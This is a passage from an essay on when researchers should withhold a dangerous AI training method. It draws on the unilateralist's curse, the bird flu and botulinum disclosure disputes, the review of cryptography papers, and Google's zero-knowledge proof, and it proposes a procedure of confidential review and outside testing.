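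The weak point is the assumption that safety researchers help capabilities no more than anyone else. Leake's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop this method, which turned awkward text predictors into useful products. The critic who did the arithmetic doubted that their work had made so much difference. If a few safety ideas have such large effects, an average is little help in deciding whether to publish a particular one.

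Other researchers replied that Leake overrates ideas. The field produces far more ideas than anyone can test, and most fail, so developers tend to ignore those that lack good experimental evidence. On this view, a researcher should think hardest before publishing a tested trick that makes training cheaper. Speculation about how a model might deceive people is less risky to publish, and it needs more criticism because there is often no simple score to show that it is wrong.

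That seems a better rule than general silence. Under it, the five researchers would be cautious about publishing a method that reduces the need for data, but they would have no reason to hide their argument that the finished system will be safe, except where it reveals the method. Kokotajlo would want them to publish that argument before the full run. Leake might still object, but someone who thinks the theory is too dangerous to discuss should also hesitate to build the system.

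### Telling caution from commercial secrecy

Bostrom distinguishes the risk that information will strengthen an enemy from the risk that a competitor will obtain a firm's intellectual property. Publishing a training method can create both risks, so a company may sincerely fear misuse and also profit from keeping the method secret. MIRI also had mixed reasons for nondisclosure. Outsiders learn most about an organization's motives when caution and profit would lead to different decisions.

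To judge why a company is withholding something, readers can start with what it withholds. Fear of misuse can explain hiding code, weights or a recipe, but it rarely explains hiding failed experiments, the number of attempts, or evidence that the system behaves badly. The more likely reason for hiding these is commercial.

Who gets access and what would end the secrecy also matter. OpenAI shared the larger versions of GPT-2 with four research organisations, partly under a non-commercial agreement, and eventually released everything. The digital rights group EFF noted that a few journalists had access to the full model before OpenAI published the research, which made the announcement look like publicity. Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

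The motives for the 2026 restrictions are harder to judge. Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos, a document describing the model and its safety tests, but limited who could use the model. It may have been worried about misuse, but an exclusive preview can also win customers. Caution would be the better explanation if Anthropic chose partners because they protect important software, and widened access as they repaired it. The temporary secrecy around OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof is a different case, because the committee said the reason was to check the proof, not that it was dangerous.

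Kokotajlo warns that project leaders and officials are likely to exaggerate the downsides of openness, so the funder should not accept the team's general statement that its method is dangerous. The team could write down who might misuse the method, what those people lack, and what would make publication safe, then let an outside expert review the answers in confidence. The funder could also ask whether the team would give up exclusive commercial rights to the theory while keeping it secret. Agreeing would show that the team wasn't keeping the theory secret for money. Refusing wouldn't prove that the danger is invented, because a team can care about both safety and profit.

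## Who should decide to withhold

Even if the five researchers can describe exactly how their method might do harm, somebody has to decide whether to publish it. At present any one of the five could publish it alone, and so could another team that found the same method. If some of these people think publication is safe, the method will become public, because those who disagree cannot stop them.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this problem the unilateralist's curse. It can arise even if everyone wants only to do good and nobody is biased towards publishing. The most optimistic person acts first, and that person has probably overestimated the benefits. Similarly, the winner of an auction may have paid too much, since all the other bidders thought the item was worth less (Armstrong, 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist's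 Curse*).

### How quickly the risk grows

Suppose ten researchers know of a dangerous result, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9^10, or 35 per cent, so the chance that at least one of them publishes is 65 per cent. With 20 researchers, the chance is 88 per cent. If six of the ten had to agree before anyone published, the chance would be only about 0.015 per cent, or one in 6,800.

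The same arithmetic applies to funding the full-scale run. If the team approaches ten funders, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging the system safe, the team has a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one who will pay. A funder should therefore ask who has already refused, and why.

Bostrom and colleagues use a more general model, in which each person's estimate of the value of publishing is the true value plus a random error. In one example the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1, so publication does moderate harm. A single person would wrongly think it beneficial 16 per cent of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 50 per cent. If the harm were much greater, fewer people would mistake it for a benefit. The curse therefore matters most for results that are harmful but not obviously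 so.

People who could publish the same result often don't know about one another. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction. He vowed to tell nobody, though he correctly assumed that others were doing similar experiments. When war broke out he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he told colleagues, which started Britain's bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether he was wrong to speak.

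### Shared mistakes and vetoes

A vote works very well in the first example because the ten researchers make their mistakes independently. In practice, people who have read the same papers or work for the same company often make the same mistakes. Suppose each researcher still has a 10 per cent chance of error, but half of that risk comes from a shared source, such as a faulty experiment that misleads all ten. The table shows the chance that they publish the dangerous result.

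| How the ten make mistakes | Any one can publish | Six must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 65% | 0.015% |
| Half the risk is shared | 45% | 5% |
| Always together | 10% | 10% |

When anyone can publish, shared mistakes reduce the risk that a dangerous result gets out, because ten people who think alike are less likely to include one who misjudges it. But shared mistakes make the vote more than 300 times as likely to fail, so a committee should include people from different fields and employers, who write down their opinions before hearing anyone else's.

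A veto creates the opposite problem. Suppose the result is safe and useful, each of the ten has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, and any one of them can block it. The chance that somebody blocks it is then 65 per cent. If publication needs six votes instead, that chance falls to about 0.16 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues treat the veto problem as the same curse in reverse, and compare it to the vetoes of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council.

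Some extra caution is reasonable, because a committee can publish a withheld result later but cannot take back a published one. It could require seven or eight votes out of ten to publish. It should also set a date for reconsidering any refusal, because a mistaken one may otherwise last forever.

### Deferring to a group

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by just enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. The obvious first step is to share evidence and reasons with the others, but sharing the evidence may itself be dangerous, and well-informed people often still disagree.

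Someone who can't talk to the others can still correct for the unilateralist's curse by asking what to believe about a result if everyone else has decided against publishing it. Sensible bidders similarly offer less than they think an item is worth. In one version of the model, where a result is as likely to be beneficial as harmful, each of four people should publish only if they estimate its value at more than 1, instead of more than 0. This reduces the chance that somebody publishes from about 50 per cent to 9 per cent if the true value is −1, but only from nearly 100 per cent to 94 per cent if it is +1. However, people can rarely put such numbers on a real decision, as Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge.

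They also suggest that people "comply in action, defy in thought", keeping their own opinions but letting the group decide what to do. They could follow an existing law or custom, hold a majority vote or, if a vote is impossible, imagine how one would go. Even letting the tallest person decide would lift the curse, since that person is no more likely than anyone else to be an optimist. But few people would accept this rule, and it offers no protection if the tallest person has poor judgement.

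A vote also requires deciding who can take part. If only people able to publish can vote, the result may lean towards publication, because some who thought the research dangerous will have stopped before they had anything to publish. The people whom publication might harm would have no vote either. A vote among the five researchers would have both problems.

The main objection to conformity is that people who defied their colleagues have done a great deal of good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, though most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is not at all clear whether conformity would have improved history, and the essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this concession.

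They reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures. Scholars in the past may also have deferred too much to authority, in which case the curse partly corrected that bias. Scientists now win prizes for originality, so the bias toward deference has probably weakened. A vote that included outsiders might have supported Ellsberg.

That last reply makes the principle hard to use, because a potential whistleblower can get either answer by changing who is counted. It helps to consider what the person wants to reveal and to whom. An engineer who thinks the team's system is unsafe shouldn't need a majority of colleagues to agree before telling a regulator in confidence, because a mistaken warning does limited damage. That reasoning doesn't extend to publishing the whole method, which could do more damage.

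### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two groups altered H5N1, a bird flu virus that can be deadly to people, so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use to study how flu might spread among people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin submitted its paper to *Nature*, and Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands submitted its paper to *Science*. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) whether the journals should publish the papers.

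In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the papers without the details that would let others make the viruses. It was worried about bioterrorism and about accidents if more laboratories took up the work (Butler and Ledford, *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*). In February 2012 a World Health Organization panel instead supported full publication, MDedge reports.

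The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised versions. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications. The majority now thought the mutations did not appear to make a virus both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. CIDRAP News' *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* (2012) reports one clarification, that Fouchier's virus had killed only ferrets given very large doses directly into the windpipe, not those that caught it through the air. The majority also saw new evidence that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for a pandemic.

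The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would help people misuse the virus in the near future. They also doubted that officials could make much use of the mutations soon, because existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible virus before it spread. They had shared the same evidence with the majority at the same meeting and still disagreed. If any one member could have blocked a paper, Fouchier's would have stayed unpublished.

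The reversal had another cause. Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013), some of them current or former board members, recall in the editorial *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research of Concern* that the board learned before its second vote that redaction was not feasible. Export controls, among other things, meant the journals had to publish either all of the methods and results or none of them. If this account is right, the board was choosing in March between full publication and none, so its vote is weak evidence of whether full publication was better than redaction. The board still saw a critical need for a way to give sensitive details only to people with a legitimate use for them.

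The board could only advise. The Dutch government considered whether it could use export controls to block Fouchier's paper, and Casadevall and colleagues report that it later required an export licence to publish an H5N1 paper. One country's rules therefore may not settle whether international research is published. If each government decides for itself, the results may become available to everyone once one government allows publication.

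Paul Keim, the board's acting chairman, said his own view of the papers depended on which experiments would come next. A new US policy had reassured him by allowing government agencies to ask for voluntary redaction, classify research or withdraw its funding, according to National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*. The board also said that scientists should identify such risks early in a project, long before they have a manuscript. The five researchers should choose a decision-maker before the pilot runs, since a successful pilot will make everyone keener to announce the result.

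### The voluntary review of cryptography papers

Cryptographers had a similar dispute with the US government in the 1970s. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, feared that public research would help other governments hide their messages. Martin Hellman, a leading researcher at Stanford University, tried to avoid causing trouble, but the agency would not tell him which subjects to stay away from, according to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) in Stanford's magazine. Reviewers can give researchers very little guidance if they keep their criteria secret.

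In 1980 the American Council on Education set up a group to find a compromise. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes the system the group recommended. Authors could send a paper to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal. The agency could then ask for changes, deletions or a delay, and would explain its reasons as far as possible. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two appointed by the head of the NSA and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals had to take part or comply.

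By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers under this system. It found security problems in only two, and everyone involved was satisfied with how these were resolved. The computer scientist George Davida, the only member of the group to vote against the plan, feared that a voluntary system would become compulsory. The NSA worried instead that a "blockbuster" paper reporting a radical breakthrough might slip through. The five researchers claim to have this kind of result, so a good record with ordinary papers would not show that such a system could handle theirs.

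The NSA had already missed one breakthrough when it reviewed and approved a grant application from Ron Rivest. He used the money to help develop RSA, the encryption method that came to protect most encrypted internet traffic. According to an internal NSA history, the application's wording was too general for the agency to spot the threat.

In 1989 one person defeated the voluntary system. Ralph Merkle, a researcher at Xerox, had written a paper on fast encryption, and Xerox executives said the NSA had asked them not to publish it. *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* (Markoff, 1989) reports that a reviewer gave a copy to John Gilmore, a computer consultant, who sent it to more than 8,000 sites around the world. The NSA said it had no record of reviewing the paper and that it approved about 93 per cent of the papers it received.

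Gilmore argued in *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available* (1989) that encryption would protect privacy and make computer viruses harder to write. He also pointed out that Xerox had circulated Merkle's paper for months without conditions. He wrote that Merkle wanted the work released, but Markoff reports that Merkle sent the sites a letter disagreeing with what Gilmore had done.

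Gilmore's action fits the pattern of the unilateralist's curse, but it isn't clear that he was mistaken. Bobby Ray Inman, who ran the NSA when the review system began, later said that foreign users had adopted encryption much more slowly than he expected, and that the damage was smaller than he had feared. He said that in hindsight he would have been more interested in how soon researchers could make encryption available to protect companies' information. Hellman also had regrets, although events had largely proved him right. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that in the heat of the dispute he had listened to his ego instead of working out what was right.

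The review lasted about a decade, then "fell apart", in Inman's words, as uses for cryptography multiplied. Wallerstein had warned that this kind of review might not suit other fields. Cryptography then had a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA understood the subject well. AI is far larger. No agency could read all its papers closely, but one could review a small number of results flagged by their authors or funders.

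### Review inside AI laboratories

AI developers mostly decide for themselves what to publish. OpenAI set its own timetable for releasing GPT-2, and MIRI chose to keep most of its research private. Internal reviewers can see all the evidence, begin early and keep the method confidential. But they share an employer, much of their information and an interest in the company's success, so they are likely to make the same mistakes, and even their unanimous agreement may be little more reliable than one careful person's judgment.

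OpenAI's guidelines give senior leaders a veto over training runs. A similar veto over publication would work less well because it would make it easy to keep results secret, and a company often benefits from secrecy. It also would not bind rival companies. If several laboratories find the same method, the most optimistic of them can still publish it even if the others withhold it.

Conferences are more independent. NeurIPS rejected four papers on ethical grounds in 2020, after consulting ethics advisers. But conferences review work only after it is finished, and researchers can post a rejected paper online.

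AI researchers seem fairly willing to accept review. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading conferences. Of the respondents, 20 per cent strongly agreed and 39 per cent somewhat agreed that research institutions should review work for possible harm before publication. The question described review as a serious discussion of the ethical implications, so the 59 per cent who agreed did not necessarily want anyone to have the power to block a paper.

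The respondents also valued openness, but how much they wanted depended on what was being shared. While 84 per cent thought researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, only 22 per cent said the same of the trained model. They thought researchers should be encouraged to release code and training data, but not required to. The five researchers refuse to give even the high-level description, so most of these respondents would probably object.

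The survey took place in September and October 2019, while OpenAI was still releasing GPT-2 in stages, and opinions may have changed since. Of the 3,030 researchers contacted, 524 (17 per cent) answered at least part of it. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in universities, but Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between academic and industry researchers in what they wanted to share.

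The survey's respondents also rated, from 0 to 3, how much they trusted various bodies to shape advanced AI in the public interest. Non-governmental scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations scored highest, both above 2. Researchers working in the United States gave the US military 0.73, while the American public had given it 1.56 in an earlier survey. The United Nations scored 1.74 among researchers and 1.06 among the public. A body that researchers would obey might therefore have trouble persuading the public, and vice versa.

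For the team's theory, a small panel would be better than the team or the funder deciding alone. Most of its members should come from outside the team and have no financial interest in the theory. The funder should not choose them all, because it might also profit from secrecy. They could include a specialist in training large models, a security expert and someone who can speak for the people at risk. The team should agree in advance to accept the panel's decision. Otherwise it could ignore a refusal, as Gilmore ignored the NSA's reported request.

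### What the law lets developers redact

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish documents about how they manage catastrophic risks. A developer may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

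The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where these are needed to assess or reduce serious risks. They may leave out details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, but they agree to give the EU's AI Office the unredacted documents unless national security law prevents it.

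Both sets of rules concern safety documents, and neither requires anyone to publish a new training method. The team could therefore comply and still keep its theory secret, but keeping the whole safety argument secret would be harder.

US rules on dangerous biological research have focused on whether scientists should do an experiment in the first place. An executive order of May 2025 suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more harmful or better at spreading, and required officials to revise or replace the policy the government had issued a year earlier. Controlling funding lets officials act before there is anything to redact, as the NSABB had wanted. It has less effect on AI companies, which can pay for their own experiments.

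## Letting others check a result that is withheld

A panel that agrees to keep the team's method secret may be acting on a mistake. The theory could be false, or the method could be less dangerous than the team believes, and secrecy prevents the people most likely to notice from checking. California researchers made this kind of mistake in 2013 when they reported a new toxin.

### A toxin that existing medicine could stop

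In October 2013, a team led by Stephen Arnon at the California Department of Public Health announced a new type of botulinum toxin, the nerve poison that causes botulism. They had found it in a sample from a sick baby. It was the first new type in more than 40 years, and none of the available antitoxins stopped it in their experiments. CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details* reports that the team left the toxin's genetic sequence out of their two papers so that nobody could make the toxin before an effective antitoxin existed. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* normally requires authors to put such sequences in a public database, but made an exception.

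The researchers had a reasonable case for keeping the sequence from the public. Even a reviewer who thought the paper had little value without it agreed that immediate release was too risky, and suggested waiting a year or two. But the researchers also kept the sequence and the bacteria from laboratories that could have checked their claim. NPR (2014) found that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, first asked for the bacteria in 2011. In May 2012 Arnon met officials from several agencies, who wanted to test existing treatments and new vaccines against the toxin. The CDC did not receive the bacteria until January 2014.

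CDC scientists then found that the antitoxin in the government's emergency stockpile worked, NPR reported. In December 2014, Food and Drug Administration scientists, who knew of the CDC's early results, published the sequence. The CDC and its partners at the University of Wisconsin published their own study in June 2015. Its first author, Susan Maslanka of the CDC, told CIDRAP that the California team might have used a weaker antitoxin, though she called this a guess.

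Arnon seems to have been sincerely worried. When a German researcher asked for the sequence, Arnon told him to search the internet for Iran and botulinum toxin, apparently because he feared Iran might make a weapon. His department told journalists that federal agencies had wanted the sequence withheld, then admitted that this was untrue. It later said it had chosen to proceed carefully because there was no immediate threat.

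The researchers withheld the sequence because they thought no antitoxin worked. They also withheld the bacteria, which kept others from discovering that one did. The delay would have done more harm if they had been right, because federal laboratories would have lost more than two years of looking for a treatment.

Paul Keim, who had chaired the US biosecurity board during the bird flu dispute, thought the journal was right to publish a warning without the sequence. But he said in the same journal in 2015 that other laboratories could have received the bacteria sooner, perhaps even before publication, and that the researchers could have shared the sequence in confidence. He suggested either giving such data to a third party with no stake in the research or setting a date for its release, so that scientists could not use security as an excuse to hold back their competitors.

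### Google's zero-knowledge proof

In 2026, Google tried to withhold a result while still letting others check it. Bitcoin and many other systems rely on elliptic-curve cryptography, which is secure because ordinary computers cannot solve a certain mathematical problem in any reasonable time. A large enough quantum computer could solve it with Shor's algorithm, known since the 1990s. Nobody has built such a computer, but people who run these systems need to know how large it would have to be so they can judge how soon to replace the cryptography.

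*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 30 March 2026) estimated that a quantum computer with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, its basic units, could break a key in minutes. Earlier estimates called for nearly 20 times as many qubits. The reduction came largely from more efficient circuits, the sequences of operations the computer would carry out.

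The team published the estimates but withheld the circuits, which it thought might help attackers. It also worried that an unsupported estimate, even a wrong one, could do damage by frightening cryptocurrency owners. It supplied a zero-knowledge proof to support the estimates.

Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* illustrates zero-knowledge proofs with a program that adds two secret numbers. Someone can prove that the program ran correctly and gave 5 without revealing whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. In Google's case, the secret was a circuit, and the program tested it.

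1. Google published a checking program that takes a circuit as its secret input.
2. The program calculates the circuit's hash, a short code that serves as a fingerprint because any change to the circuit changes the code.
3. It generates 9,024 test problems from the circuit itself. Google could not pick easy problems, because changing the circuit would also change the problems.
4. It simulates the circuit on every problem, checks the answers and counts the resources used. An ordinary computer can do this because Google used only circuits of a kind that is easy to simulate.
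5. Other software records each step of the program's run and turns the record into a short proof that the program finished without finding a fault. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the circuit.

If a circuit gave wrong answers on more than 1 per cent of inputs, its chance of passing all 9,024 tests would be at most 0.99^9,024, which is less than 1 in 10^39, so trying many such circuits until one passed by chance would be hopeless. A circuit that was wrong on only one input in 10,000 would pass about 41 per cent of the time, but Shor's algorithm can tolerate errors that rare.

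The proof covers only point addition, one step of the attack. The rest of Google's case depends on other evidence, as the table shows for the circuit that uses fewer qubits. Each logical qubit is an error-corrected unit made of hundreds of physical qubits. Toffoli gates are the operations that mostly determine how long the attack takes.

| Google's claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Its circuit performs point addition with at most 1,175 logical qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates | The zero-knowledge proof |
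| The whole attack needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates | A standard calculation from the cost of point addition |
| Fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could run the attack in minutes | Assumptions about a machine that nobody has built |
| Publishing the circuit would be too dangerous | Google's judgement |

The whole attack performs point addition 28 times. Each time, it also needs about 200,000 gates to look up stored values, which brings the count to about 2.9 million gates per addition. The total is about 81 million gates, which is within the published limit.

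Symbolic Software's *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress* accepts this reasoning but notes that the proof neither covers it nor shows how errors build up over the 28 additions. As a rough check, if each addition went wrong 1 per cent of the time and the errors were independent, all 28 would be right about 75 per cent of the time. This gap hardly weakens the warning, since it means only that an attacker might sometimes have to rerun the attack. The hardware assumptions are a bigger source of doubt, because engineers have achieved the required error rates only on much smaller machines.

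### A forged proof and a reproduced result

About two weeks after Google's announcement, the security company Trail of Bits published its own proof, which seemed to show a far better circuit, with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates. The circuit actually used almost 6 million Toffoli gates, but Google's original verification software accepted the proof. Trail of Bits had found bugs in the software that made it possible to understate a circuit's resource use and to include operations that a quantum computer can't perform.

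Google fixed the bugs and revised its paper in April. The forgery did not affect its scientific claim, since Google had the circuits it described. But until the fix, an outsider could not have told Google's proof from a fake made by someone who had found the same bugs. Trail of Bits concluded that zero-knowledge proofs move trust from scientific experts to software and the people who write it. Trail of Bits found the bugs only because Google had published the checking program and clear instructions for using it. A funder offered such a proof should therefore insist that the program be public, and pay someone to attack it.

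On 1 June, 63 days after Google's paper appeared, the French researcher Schrottenloher (2026) published circuits that matched Google's in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, and released the code. The circuits used slightly more qubits than Google's but about a tenth fewer Toffoli gates. An open contest then produced still better circuits. The table gives the resources needed for one point addition.

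| Circuit | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |
| Contest circuit, adapted to the full attack | 1,162 | 1.7 million |

*ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest, in which more than 100 participants and their AI agents built on one another's published work. Each circuit's score was its number of qubits multiplied by its number of gates. By 26 July the lowest score was half of Google's, but the contest task was easier because one of the two points to be added was ordinary data rather than held in the quantum computer. The adapted circuit in the table removes that advantage and still scores about a third lower than Google's. Long and colleagues caution that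 the two groups counted resources and errors somewhat differently.

### What Google gained by withholding the circuits

Craig Gidney, who found the improvement at Google, had not expected it to stay secret until the end of the year. His team had already published the main technique in a paper about a different quantum algorithm, as he explained in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026). Schrottenloher read the team's earlier papers and worked out the rest.

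Gidney originally planned to publish the circuits but met resistance. He thought it unlikely, but possible, that a quantum computer able to run the attack would exist within years, before some companies replaced their cryptography. In that case the details might help attackers more than defenders, so the team settled on the proof as a compromise.

When Google announced the result, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) urged other researchers to use the same approach. Two months later Gidney, their co-author, decided that its benefits were negligible and wrote, "We should just publish openly." He argued that announcing a secret solution attracts many more people to the problem, makes the solution easier to find because people know it exists, and shows criminals and hostile governments whom to threaten for the details.

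The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had doubted from the start that the secret would last. In *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, he compared withholding the result to the decision of Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who in 1940 calculated how much uranium a bomb would need and did not publish the answer. The security experts he most respected rejected the comparison. They told him that decades of experience favoured publication, even if it alarmed people who still used vulnerable systems.

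Google gave defenders a credible warning without waiting for anyone to reproduce the work. Symbolic Software considered the evidence incomplete but still advised its clients to make all new systems resistant to quantum attacks. It reasoned that wasting some money by switching too early is better than risking the permanent loss of secrets by switching too late. But publishing the circuits would have supported the same warning with stronger evidence. Google's own deadline for replacing its vulnerable cryptography is 2029, so two months of secrecy gave defenders very little extra time, and nobody yet had a machine that could run the attack.

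A method might stay secret longer if it doesn't follow from published work. The five researchers should therefore ask how much of the theory a capable rival could piece together from their earlier papers, talks and software. If a rival could piece together most of it, withholding the rest will gain them little.

### What the team could prove without revealing the theory

A zero-knowledge proof works only for a statement that a program can check. The five researchers could use one to prove that they have a model with at most 100 million parameters that answers 90 per cent of certain test questions correctly. They would have to commit to the model before anyone chose the questions, or they could train it on the answers.

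It would be much harder to prove that they had trained the model according to their theory with a fifth of the usual data, because the proof would have to cover every step of training. Trail of Bits notes that proving every step takes a lot of computation even for ordinary programs. For anything but a tiny model, it would probably be easier to let a trusted outsider watch the training.

The team cannot prove the safety claim, because nobody knows how to write a program that checks whether a system will do serious harm. They could prove that the model passed a particular safety test, but someone would still have to judge whether that test was good enough.

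### Hash commitments

The team could also put its theory in a file and publish only the file's hash. If it later released the file, anyone could recalculate the hash and confirm that the team had written exactly that text by the date it published the hash.

Scientists used a cruder version of this centuries ago. A reader of Aaronson's blog recalls that Robert Hooke first published his law of springs as an anagram and explained it two years later. This let him claim priority without telling his rivals what he had found.

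A hash is easy to publish, but it gives no evidence that the theory is true. A dishonest team could also commit to 20 different predictions and later reveal only the one that came true, so any team should give the panel a complete list of its commitments. If the secret is short, the team should add a long random string to the file before calculating the hash. Otherwise an outsider could try likely texts until one produced the same hash.

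A hash is most useful to the funder before the pilot run, because it stops the team from changing its predictions after seeing the results. It also weakens one excuse for refusing confidential review, since a team that fears losing credit can use the hash to establish when it had the idea before showing it to reviewers.

### Confidential reviewers and managed access

Reviewers who promise confidentiality can look for mistakes that no prepared test would reveal. Outsiders need to know what they could judge. Even the distinguished physicists who approved OpenAI's Yang–Mills code did not claim to fully understand the written proof.

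Managed access gives sensitive material to a larger group of vetted people under stated conditions. When the California researchers announced their toxin, David Relman, a member of the biosecurity board, complained in an editorial that science had only two options for such information, unrestricted publication and official secrecy. CIDRAP reports that he wanted an option between the two, though he expected any such limits to work only temporarily.

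*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) used an arrangement of this kind. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen orders for dangerous sequences. In 2023, researchers at Microsoft noticed that this software often missed AI-designed versions of potentially dangerous proteins. According to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), the researchers told a consortium of DNA makers and federal experts, then helped develop fixes for the software. They published the paper only afterwards.

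The researchers and the journal still held back some of the data and software. They asked IBBIS, a biosecurity nonprofit, to decide who had a legitimate need for them, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes several tiers of access. IBBIS's role is similar to that of the independent third party Keim had proposed ten years earlier, so the researchers cannot turn away a critic or a competitor on their own.

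It also helped that the people who could fix the problem learned of it first. Google could not easily have arranged this, because replacing the cryptography behind Bitcoin takes years and requires many independent people to agree. In the botulinum case, the laboratories that could have tested treatments had to wait.

Later laboratory work by Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues, published with the US standards agency NIST, suggests that the immediate danger was limited. They found that AI tools could not yet reliably redesign a protein so that it both kept working and escaped screening. The screening software did have a gap, but a design that gets past it will not necessarily work as a weapon. They also found that laboratory tests like these take a lot of time, skill and money, which helps to explain why people often announce a danger before anyone has measured it.

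Managed access has drawbacks. Somebody has to check applicants and keep the material secure, and a cautious gatekeeper may favour people from famous institutions. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* recommends stricter access for riskier tools, balanced against the need to treat users fairly.

Each additional reader also increases the risk of a leak. If each person with access has an independent 2 per cent chance of leaking the method within a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 10 per cent with five reviewers and 64 per cent with 50 approved users. The panel should therefore begin with a few reviewers and widen access only when a particular check needs more people.

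### Tests on a system the team keeps private

Outsiders can also test the team's trained model without learning how it works, as ARC Prize did when it ran GPT-6 Astra on its own games. The testers can record the hash of the model's file at the start and check it at each test to make sure the team hasn't switched models.

These tests can miss rare failures. If a model does something dangerous once in 1,000 attempts, a test of 500 attempts will miss it 61 per cent of the time.

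The methods fit together because they answer different questions.

| Method | What it can establish | Main cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | The team had this exact text by this date | Almost none | Whether the text is true |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A precisely defined test gave the claimed result | Specialist programming and computation | Bugs in the checking program, and anything the test omits |
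| Confidential review | Experts who read the method found no serious fault | Weeks of expert time | Reviewers' mistakes and possible leaks |
| Managed access | Other groups can repeat the work | Vetting users and protecting the material | More possible leaks |
| Outside tests | How the system performs on tasks the team didn't choose | Testers' time and computing | Why it works, and rare failures |

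For the five researchers, confidential review and outside tests would be more useful than a zero-knowledge proof. The funder can easily find a few people both sides trust, and they can examine the safety argument, which a zero-knowledge proof can't cover. Google was addressing millions of strangers, many of them suspicious of large companies, so it had more reason to want evidence that anyone could check.

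### A procedure for the five researchers

The funder and the team could agree on the following steps before the funder pays anything for the full run. They would appoint the panel first.

1. In the first week, the team writes down the theory, its predictions for the pilot, the results that would count against it, and its reasons for thinking the method dangerous. It gives the document to the panel and publishes the hash.
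2. Over the next two months, two reviewers who have not conferred read the document in confidence. They check the theory and the safety argument. They also check the claim of danger, including whether existing defences would already cope.
3. If neither reviewer finds a fatal flaw, outsiders run the pilot on the team's computers, disconnected from the internet. They compare the new method with a well-tuned standard one, and choose the final test questions only after recording the hashes of both trained models.
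4. If the pilot succeeds, the panel gives a description of the method to one independent group, which writes its own program under a confidentiality agreement. The team has 30 days to supply whatever the group needs. If it misses the deadline, the funder stops paying, so the group can't be left waiting for years as the CDC was.
5. The panel gives the funder a full report that includes failed runs and anything the reviewers could not judge. It publishes a shorter version, leaving out only what would help someone copy the method, and explains the omissions, much as California's law requires for redacted safety documents.
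6. The funder considers the full run only if the independent group has reproduced the effect and the reviewers accept the safety argument for a system of the planned size.

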